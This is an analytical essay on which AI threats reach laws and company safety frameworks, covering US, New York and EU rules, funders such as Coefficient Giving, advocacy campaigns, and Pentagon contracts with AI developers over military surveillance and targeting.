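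New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same three categories and the same federal exemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Wiley also notes that the law is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

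### The European code

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A company can decline to sign the code, but it still has to comply with the Act.

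As CSET explains, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types they should consider, including risks to public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A company could therefore decide that its model creates a systemic risk of abusive surveillance and test for it, but it would have to make the case itself, which it doesn't have to do for CBRN risks.

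The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies only to models, "and not AI systems". Software that an army builds to combine phone records with drone footage is a system and may contain no general-purpose model.

### Washington's turn to cyberattacks

The latest federal rules centre on cyber capabilities rather than pathogens. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials will use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order asks developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out using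 this process to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports this and treats the result as licensing in practice. The Congressional Research Service links the action to advanced cyber capabilities. By early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, so outsiders had little way to check whether it tested for anything besides cyber capabilities.

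These events count against a simple version of the complaint about biological weapons. The most forceful federal action against a frontier model so far was about hacking, and the order behind the new testing process doesn't use biology as a criterion for which models it covers.

The government treats its own use of AI differently. On 5 June, three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the use of AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells agencies to get AI companies' strongest models into wide use among national security staff. Although the memorandum requires those systems to be reliable, controllable and lawful, it gives officials a reason to adopt a model, whereas the order gives them a reason to examine it before its release.

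### Why military uses are exempt

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses an army's system, the Act can apply to that use. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. The 2023 US executive order on AI exempted AI in national security systems from its testing guidelines and left military and intelligence uses largely to a separate memorandum.

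The legal reasons for these exemptions differ. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act's preamble cites this, along with the view that international law is a better framework for governing lethal force. The Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work. In the United States, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause prevents a state from directly regulating the federal government's operations, which probably explains the exemption in SB 53.

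These reasons are real but may not require exemptions this wide. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a government orders telecoms companies to give data to its security agencies, because the order imposes duties on the companies. By similar reasoning, the EU might have been able to impose some duties on companies that sell AI to armies, such as keeping records of known errors. California might likewise have been able to require developers to assess the risks of selling to any government, without regulating how the Pentagon fights. Courts haven't settled either point, and legislators had political reasons not to test them.

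Armies are still subject to other law, including the laws of war. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether new weapons and methods of warfare would be lawful to use. The United States hasn't joined, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy and has a separate directive on autonomous weapons. Human rights law can limit surveillance, especially domestic surveillance.

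SB 53 requires a private company to publish its assessment before or when it releases a model. Armies are responsible for their own weapons reviews, which they rarely publish. Software that only recommends targets may not get such a review if officials don't consider it a weapon or a method of warfare. Military AI is therefore still subject to law, but the exemptions exclude it from the rules that produce public evidence. Proposals to change this have moved to UN talks and US defence bills.

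### Company frameworks and usage policies

Frontier developers have written safety frameworks, most of which promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. Companies revise these documents often, so the table compares the versions in force at the end of 2025: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

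| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | Under study | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under study | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Usage policy | Threshold |
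| Military surveillance and targeting | Usage policy | Usage policy | Usage policy |

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, but the new version kept thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The companies disagree about cyberattacks and manipulation, so they haven't simply copied one another. None of them has a threshold for the last row.

A usage policy is a weaker tool. It bans certain uses, and the company can suspend customers it catches breaking the rules, but it doesn't usually require a test before release. The company can also change the policy or make exceptions. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic has restricted surveillance and weapons work, but since 2024 it has been able to negotiate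 exceptions with selected government customers.

These restrictions can still greatly affect a particular contract, but a company could follow all of them without learning how often its model mistakes civilians for combatants.

### Chemistry inside CBRN

Of the four kinds of weapon covered by the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), developers test for biological weapons in the most detail. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that AI companies use biology as a stand-in for chemistry, although the two kinds of weapon need different materials, equipment and supply chains. A model could become more dangerous in chemistry while its biology scores stayed the same.

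The newsletter attributes this criticism to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, but the attribution is weakly supported. In its notes, the newsletter cites "independent commentary" from November 2025 for the point, four months before the OPCW published its report. The claim that frontier tests neglect chemistry does not appear in the executive summary or the discussion of misuse in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the closest passage, the OPCW's experts note that a proposal for "red-flag" tests of biological design tools focuses mainly on biology, and suggest that similar tests might suit tools for planning chemical synthesis.

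Better evidence comes from the developers and the 2023 order. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that it wasn't running its own tests specific to chemical risks because it was prioritizing biological ones. The 2023 order put "a particular focus on biological weapons" in its section on CBRN threats and commissioned a national study of AI and biosecurity, though its instruction to the Energy Department to build testing tools also covered chemistry.

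osint4cbrne lists several chemical tests for AI models, including one with more than 30,000 prompts, but they mostly measure a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry or whether it refuses to discuss it. For biology, researchers have also run uplift trials with human participants.

Giving biology priority is defensible because pathogens, unlike nerve agents, can spread from person to person. But chemical threats have had lower priority despite early warning. The OPCW describes a widely cited experiment, published in 2022, in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. However, that model was specialised, and today's state laws would not cover it, just as they don't cover specialised biological tools. The OPCW also warns that some synthesis-planning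 tools are available with little or no check on who is using them.

### How a named threat gathers more evidence

Once an official text names a threat, people have to work on it, and their work gives the next author a reason to name it again. The 2023 order shows the first steps. It gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission the biosecurity study. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, after consulting AI companies and outside testers. The Energy Department had 270 days to develop a plan for testing tools and, as far as its funding allowed, carry it out. Each task needed staff and was likely to produce findings that later officials could cite.

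SB 53 then turned company practice into law. Its findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer was reporting consistently, so reporting should be mandatory and standardised. New York's legislators repeated that reasoning almost word for word. A developer that had chosen to set a threshold for biological weapons could now expect its rivals to need one too.

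Templates spread the lists further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample *Safety and Security Framework* for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on a draft of the EU code and secondarily on a study of what existing company policies have in common, so companies' early choices helped shape a document that other companies can copy. METR cautions that the sample doesn't represent its view of an ideal framework, but busy compliance teams may use it anyway. The November 2025 version, METR (2025), still has the code's four risks as its primary categories.

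Reporting requirements will keep adding documents about the threats they cover. Each new model from a large developer comes with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and California also receives regular summaries about models that companies use internally. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must report each year on safety incidents. A researcher who counts documents in 2030 will therefore find far more about CBRN weapons than about targeting software, even if nobody's opinion of either has changed.

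This account explains why named threats tend to stay named, but it doesn't show that they took attention from other threats. Named threats can also be dropped or given lower priority. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category with thresholds and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks under study. In 2026 cyberattacks overtook biological threats at the top of the federal list as models became much better at hacking, a change that self-reinforcement alone doesn't explain.

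### Whether developers name what they can measure

Defenders of the lists argue that a law for developers should cover dangers that developers can do something about. A company can ask its model about pathogens before release, compare the answers with what people can find elsewhere, and train the model to refuse. It can do much less about a military strike, which depends on the army's data, its rules for opening fire and the officer who approves the target. Much of that is secret, and a company that can't see how a customer uses its model might offer only guesses if it were made responsible for the result.

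This is a good explanation for much of the pattern, and it doesn't assume that anyone was captured or frightened. It also fits SB 53's exclusion of information that people could get elsewhere, since that exclusion is meant to isolate what the model adds.

But the lists include dangers that are hard to measure. The EU code requires every signatory to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation, although researchers have no agreed test for either. Legislators evidently accept uncertain measurements when they consider a danger serious enough. How measurable a danger is also depends on past effort. Detailed tests of whether chatbots help with virology exist because companies and governments paid biologists to write them.

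Some of the targeting threat can be measured in the same way. A developer could give its model old surveillance footage with known answers and count how often it labels a civilian as a fighter. Researchers could insert wrong recommendations into a military exercise and count how many of them officers approve. Neither test would measure deaths in a real war, just as a chatbot test doesn't measure how many people a pathogen will kill. The developer would need an army's cooperation for the second test, and a government that wanted the results could require it.

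## Funders, companies, agencies and campaigners, and the threats they raise

Somebody usually has to push for action on a danger before it gets into a law or a company's safety framework, and nobody can push for action on every danger. Research on how people choose which dangers to take up comes largely from studies of campaigns against weapons. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, studied why some weapons attract a global campaign while others that look just as bad attract none.

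### Gatekeepers and the killer robots campaign

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, examined why campaigners had helped to establish international norms against landmines and blinding lasers, while nobody at the time was seriously considering similar norms against depleted uranium ammunition or autonomous weapons. She argued that the difference depended heavily on gatekeepers, well-connected organisations whose choice to adopt an issue largely decides whether others do. In arms control, the main gatekeepers were the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, and issues they declined to adopt usually stalled, however hard the first advocates worked.

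States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before these weapons had harmed many people, so a campaign can succeed without a long list of victims. But four cases can't rule out every other explanation for why campaigns succeed.

For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues then asked gatekeepers' staff how they choose issues. They ran focus groups with practitioners from leading organisations in human security, the field concerned with protecting people rather than states. Earlier research had pointed to five influences: the person promoting an issue, the organisation that might adopt it, the political climate, the issue itself, and relations between organisations in the network. When practitioners discussed particular issues, they talked about the last two much more consistently than the other three. This is useful evidence of how staff explain their choices, though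 people don't always know or admit why they rejected an issue.

Autonomous weapons are a better test, because Carpenter had used them as an example of a neglected issue a year before Human Rights Watch took up the issue, so she can't have picked the case to suit her theory. *The Politics of Advocacy*, her World Politics Review essay on her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes*, describes how a few specialists had warned about these weapons since 2004 with almost no response. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 30 groups came to a conference in London the following April.

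The theory doesn't explain why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. Carpenter herself was puzzled that campaigners chose to campaign against weapons that did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of, rather than drones, which were already killing people and which the public cared about.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, make the puzzle harder. They point out that killer robots had no identifiable victims and that the campaign had no government willing to sponsor it. Some respected humanitarians thought such weapons might even reduce civilian deaths. Disarmament groups were also busy with campaigns on nuclear weapons and on the use of explosives in towns. (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen add that the subject was too complex for a catchy message, which is hard to accept about a campaign that began with a human-shaped robot handing out "#bankillerrobots"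 bumper stickers.)

They think Carpenter overstates the influence of gatekeepers. They compared six disarmament campaigns using links between websites, interviews and campaigners' career histories, and found the same small group of professionals running one campaign after another. These people move between organisations and steer them towards issues that suit their own expertise and ambitions. In this account, a campaign's timing depends on when staff become free and on competition to be first with a new issue. Two other campaigns were still running in 2013, so competition probably mattered more than staff availability in this case.

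If they are right, targeting software is an awkward subject for the people best placed to campaign on it. Disarmament professionals know how to get states to ban a weapon, but a program that sorts phone records doesn't look like one. Protesters faced a similar problem when they gathered outside the US Capitol in March 2026 to oppose OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A photograph in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) shows them with depictions of killer robots, although OpenAI's main products are language models.

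### Why campaigners never agreed on drones

The leading organisations, which act as gatekeepers, did work on drones, but their work never became a campaign with one message. Nylen (2021) examines why in *Targeting Drones*, a dissertation that Carpenter supervised. The study draws on 300 campaign documents, 38 interviews and fieldwork in several places. Some groups wanted governments to use drones lawfully, while others wanted to ban them.

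The disagreement mattered in January 2020, when an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. A media specialist who worked with the groups tried to arrange a joint statement. Some groups wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International hesitated. The two organisations also would not agree to a later proposal to reissue the groups' older statements. More than a month later, the groups still had no statement.

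Nylen argues that smaller groups have power too, because they can choose whether to lend legitimacy to a larger organisation's message by working with it. She calls this "inverse vetting". In Pakistan, where American drones had killed people, she found activists who distrusted international organisations and saw drones as only part of a bigger problem.

Targeting software today is much more like drones than like the killer robots of 2012. Armies already use it, some of its uses are probably lawful, and campaigners have to decide whether to oppose the software, particular strikes or the whole war. They might therefore have struggled to unite against the software even if nobody had worried about chatbots and pathogens.

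### Money for AI safety and biosecurity

The groups that warn about catastrophic AI have had one very large funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for Coefficient Giving's grant commitments.

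| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

Other funders are growing too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders, relying partly on guesswork. It estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of their combined funding in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the bulletin expects it to give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people.

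In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. These sums don't fit the complaint that money has gone mainly to the pathogen threat.

Much of the biosecurity money isn't about AI either. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a plan against engineered pathogens that relies on protective equipment, safer buildings, better detection and faster medical treatments. A good respirator works whether or not AI helped to make the pathogen. But when Coefficient Giving asked for biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, it warned that AI could lower the barriers for people who want new biological weapons.

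Companies also pay for research on the dangers they name. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes awards from a fund of more than $10 million. Several grantees were to study AI and hacking, and one, SecureBio, was to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

None of the bulletin's descriptions of the 11 funders mentions military AI, partly because the bulletin lists only funders of AI safety. A foundation that pays for work on the laws of war would not appear. A fair comparison would also need to include what Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and similar groups spend on military AI. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, also gave $97 million to CSET, which has published a lot on military AI, and made a grant to Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about autonomous weapons.

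### Fellows and experts in Washington

Those grants appear in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists working in government. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy listed 15 people in that group, all working on AI or biosecurity policy.

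The three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation in 2023 each had a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The early placements were not partisan. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The programme has since grown. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement for early 2026, reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and plans for another 35 that year. By July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), new fellows would join a community of more than 100.

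TechCongress provides the same kind of help as Horizon, through fellows who work on subjects such as cybersecurity and data privacy. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that the programme had placed 130 people in Congress by the end of 2025. Thirty of them had become permanent congressional staff.

Counting fellows also overstates how many people are raising a particular threat. One of the three senators' fellows specialised in biosecurity, and the senator's office told Politico that the fellow had little to do with AI policy. Another, at the Senate Commerce Committee, worked mostly on a law about computer chips and science funding.

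Critics told Politico that the fellowships were a way to plant a worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect a particular worldview. Together, these passages suggest that Open Philanthropy mildly preferred candidates who shared its interest but did not require them to hold particular beliefs.

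Politico's account of RAND comes closer to linking a grant to a legislator's fears. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staffers. In September, he testified in the Senate about existential risks, particularly biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

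Even this doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before the grants arrived. RAND denies that any funder can influence its conclusions. Romney's word "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened.

### Meetings and submissions

Industry gets much more of officials' time than other groups do, at least in Brussels. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of these (87%), including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

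The count doesn't cover what people talked about. Many companies probably came to argue about the cost of the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating in 2023. American lobbying records have the same weakness, because lobbyists must disclose their spending and the issues and bills they worked on, but not the arguments they made. A company that spent millions lobbying on an AI bill might have warned senators about pathogens or asked not to be regulated.

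The CeSIA essay has better evidence on which threats people raise. The think tank searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 (34%), 32 (2%) discussed biological risk, and one mentioned an AI "takeover". If wealthy funders had persuaded everyone to worry about pathogens, far more than 2% of submissions should have discussed biological risk. The search can't show how much concern there is about targeting software, because the UN limited the dialogue to non-military AI.

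In the essay, CeSIA's head argues that catastrophic risks get too little attention, roughly the opposite of the AI Now Institute's view, and acknowledges having a stake in the argument. The essay also criticizes funders for preferring research to advocacy and estimates that American AI safety has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Much of the money reported in the bulletin may therefore fund papers that legislators don't read.

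### The Pentagon contracts

AI companies warn the public about dangerous users and also sell to armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office said the awards would speed up the department's use of advanced AI and credited the companies with work on both the benefits and the risks (CDAO, 2025).

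The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns on the power of technology companies, was among the first to object. Its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that proper testing usually takes much longer than these contracts seemed to allow, and that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office.

In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) gave more details, drawn from more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies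 military uses of data at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that company engineers were working in lockstep with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. That is her interpretation, and the contracts state a broader purpose.

One clause affects who decides which threats matter. According to the AI Now Institute's extract from the article, the companies were to run risk forecasting exercises for the Pentagon and predict what dangers their future models might pose. The department had good reason to ask them, since developers know most about those models. Khlaaf called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said independent assessment would serve the public better.

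Another clause, in one of the documents, is still in dispute. It calls for OpenAI to provide "mission models" designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they should seldom refuse a request. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was labeled a draft. OpenAI said that it had never agreed to this wording, that the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department had removed the phrase when OpenAI objected.

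A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and within days said that the document was not the final version. The Pentagon later said that the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. Neither party gave The Intercept the full final text. The agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted everything under it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

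OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause. This is decent evidence that an important customer wanted a more compliant model, but the released documents don't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one. They also don't show which refusals bothered the Pentagon. Some objections could be reasonable, such as an intelligence analyst's annoyance at a chatbot that won't summarise a report on nerve gas.

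### Bad users and paying customers

If companies prefer to raise threats from bad users rather than from paying customers, we would expect them to restrict the public more than governments, and rarely to describe a customer as dangerous. Their behaviour partly fits this prediction. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But DW reported that in May 2026 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on classified military networks for "lawful operational use", a phrase that leaves the customer to judge much of what is allowed. No leading developer's safety framework has a threshold for military targeting.

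The dates fit less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI first published their frameworks in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military uses, and the Pentagon didn't award the contracts until 2025. The contracts can't explain why pathogens were on the lists from the start, though they could help explain why the companies haven't added targeting since.

Companies also warn about loss of control, a danger that comes from their own products. A firm that only wanted to blame bad users would not have raised it. The military contracts are also fairly small. Together the four awards could pay at most $800 million, and OpenAI's ran for two years, whereas Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Companies may, however, expect much more military business later.

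Several companies have also limited what the military can do with their models. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost business over it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI was taking part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, but only to turn voice commands into digital instructions, not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Google told the Washington Examiner (*Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*) that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Some Google employees had objected to classified work.

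In March 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance limits in their agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the earlier wording covered only "private information", which would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to make the point clear because "there was so much focus on this".

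Altman's explanation suggests that companies respond to pressure as well as to contracts. He said the change protected the civil liberties of Americans, and Google's statement also concerned *domestic* surveillance. Americans can cancel subscriptions or resign from technology companies, but foreigners flagged by targeting software have no such leverage, and neither protection covers them. Company interest therefore explains the neglect of foreign targeting better than it explains the emphasis on pathogens.

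### Sincere judgement

Funders and experts may focus on engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI simply because they think these are the worst dangers. If so, we would expect them to have funded work on these dangers before it was fashionable or profitable, changed their spending as the evidence changed, and supported projects that don't benefit AI companies.

Coefficient Giving does well on all three. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the 2025 letter that the organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. He says he at first doubted that the work was as important as his colleagues thought, but that steady progress in AI changed his mind.

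Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention and campaigns for better treatment of farm animals, which weakens another suspicion, that these funders care only about speculative disasters. It is evidently willing to spend money on present victims who have no vote, so it may have left out military targeting because it saw little chance of changing what armies do.

Some funders of AI safety work also have financial ties to AI companies. Politico reported that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, that an Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board, and that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Critics replied that licensing would protect those companies from competitors.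 Both could be right about different rules. The ties are a reason to check Open Philanthropy's judgement, but its interest in AI safety is older than most of them.

Sincere experts can also share a blind spot. Suppose a funder looks for talented people who are worried about catastrophe, pays for their training and later asks their advice. They will agree partly because the funder selected people with that worry, so a consensus among grantees is weaker evidence than it looks.

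### Threats that fit an agency's job

Officials may raise the threats that their agencies exist to deal with. If so, different agencies would worry about different threats, and a threat outside every agency's remit would go unmentioned. The 2023 US executive order on AI fits this well, because it could assign parts of the CBRN problem to departments that already dealt with weapons, nuclear science and domestic security. The Pentagon's digital office fits too, since its job is to get AI into use and its announcement presents frontier AI mainly as something to acquire.

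Political leaders can shrink an agency or change its task, so its mandate may reflect their priorities rather than cause them. The Pentagon, for example, halved the office whose job was to test whether military systems work. Mandates also change too slowly to explain Washington's recent shift in attention from biological weapons to hacking.

These explanations are compatible. Sincere concern probably did the most to get pathogens and loss of control onto the lists. Company interests, agency mandates and the difficulties campaigners had over drones do more to explain why military targeting has stayed off them.

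### What money can't show

A grant record shows that somebody had funding to warn about a threat, but not what they would have done without the grant or whether anyone listened. Funders look for people who already agree with them, and congressional offices that want a biosecurity fellow are likely to be interested in biosecurity already.

Comparing congressional offices that take biosecurity fellows with offices that don't can overstate the fellows' influence, because the two groups may already have differed. In an invented example, 10 of 20 offices introduce a bill on pathogens after taking a fellow (50%), compared with 8 of 80 other offices (10%). In the previous Congress, before any fellows arrived, 8 of the 20 offices (40%) and 6 of the 80 (7.5%) had introduced such bills.

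Change in offices with fellows = 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points

Change in other offices = 10% − 7.5% = 2.5 percentage points

Estimated effect = 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 percentage points

The apparent effect of 40 points has shrunk to 7.5. Even that estimate assumes interest would otherwise have grown equally in both groups. Offices that asked for a fellow and didn't get one would be a better comparison group, if Horizon would share its records.

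The same approach could test whether customers affect which threats a company mentions. Researchers could count what Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI published about military misuse before and after July 2025, and compare the counts with those for developers that had no Pentagon contract. A drop at only those four companies would be fairly good evidence that customers have an effect. Researchers would also have to check for new secrecy rules, which could cause the same drop even if the companies were just as worried.

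Interviews can uncover events that left no written record. Campaign groups never issued the proposed joint statement on Soleimani, so it would not have appeared on their websites. Nylen learned about it from the person who had tried to arrange it. Researchers could also ask company staff whether anyone proposed a threshold for military targeting and, if so, who rejected it. People tend to remember their own motives as better than they were, so it would help to check their answers against emails, drafts and career histories.

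Rejected grant applications may be the most useful records. The Frontier Model Forum's fund received more than 100 proposals, and Coefficient Giving says it turns down many, including good ones. If researchers applied to study targeting software and funders kept refusing them, that would be evidence of gatekeeping. If hardly anyone applied, the problem would be a shortage of people with the skills and security clearances to do the work.

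## How military surveillance and targeting reached the agenda, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues published *Mind the Gap*, the fullest statement of the complaint that AI policy neglects military targeting. Few politicians were discussing the subject then. By the end of 2026, American judges and senators had argued about military AI, as had diplomats from scores of countries. We can now check the paper's premises against events and see what the surge of attention achieved.

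### The premises of *Mind the Gap*

The argument rests on four claims:

- Policy debate about the dangers of general-purpose models centres on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons.
- Armies already use AI to find targets, and its mistakes kill civilians.
- Rules that depend on a model's computing power miss these uses.
- Companies train commercial models on personal data, which can then feed surveillance and target lists.

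Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider removing personal data from the material used to train commercial models. They add that military AI may need to stay entirely separate from those models.

The claim about CBRN weapons fairly described the rules that officials were writing for frontier developers in 2024, but not AI policy in general, since the categories that include weapons and dangerous capabilities cover at most about a third of federal AI documents. Khlaaf and colleagues also make a causal claim, that the focus on CBRN "occluded" a conversation about targeting. Yet they leave open whether people left targeting out to weaken regulation or simply hadn't considered it, and a fixation on pathogens could explain only the second possibility.

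Their evidence on civilian deaths comes from three systems that Israel has used in Gaza: Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model, so their evidence of harm is about specialised software, while many of their proposals are about commercial models. To connect the two, they call the Israeli systems a precedent and list what companies had been offering the Pentagon. One idea was to use pictures from the image generator DALL-E to help military computers interpret a battlefield. Primer Technologies advertised a product that writes targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI presented an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command.

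Those were pitches and advertisements, so the evidence for this part of the case was weak in 2024. It is now much stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the Pentagon uses its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. It also cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Armies now use general-purpose models in the way that Khlaaf and colleagues feared. None of these reports gives the number of civilians who have died as a result.

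Their criticism of computing thresholds is correct but may address the wrong part of the law. They note that almost no model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 order, that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less computing power, and that a small model built for one military task may do that task better. The threshold is therefore a crude filter, but the order largely set military uses aside. Lowering the threshold to zero would have required companies to report on more models, but it would not have made the Pentagon's own targeting software easier to inspect.

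Khlaaf and colleagues also doubt that keeping a model's weights secret helps. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) Attackers can query a model through its public interface to recover some of its training data, or use its answers to train an imitation. That is a real weakness, but Khlaaf and colleagues go too far when they call the discussion of weights "futile", because either attack yields less than stealing the whole model.

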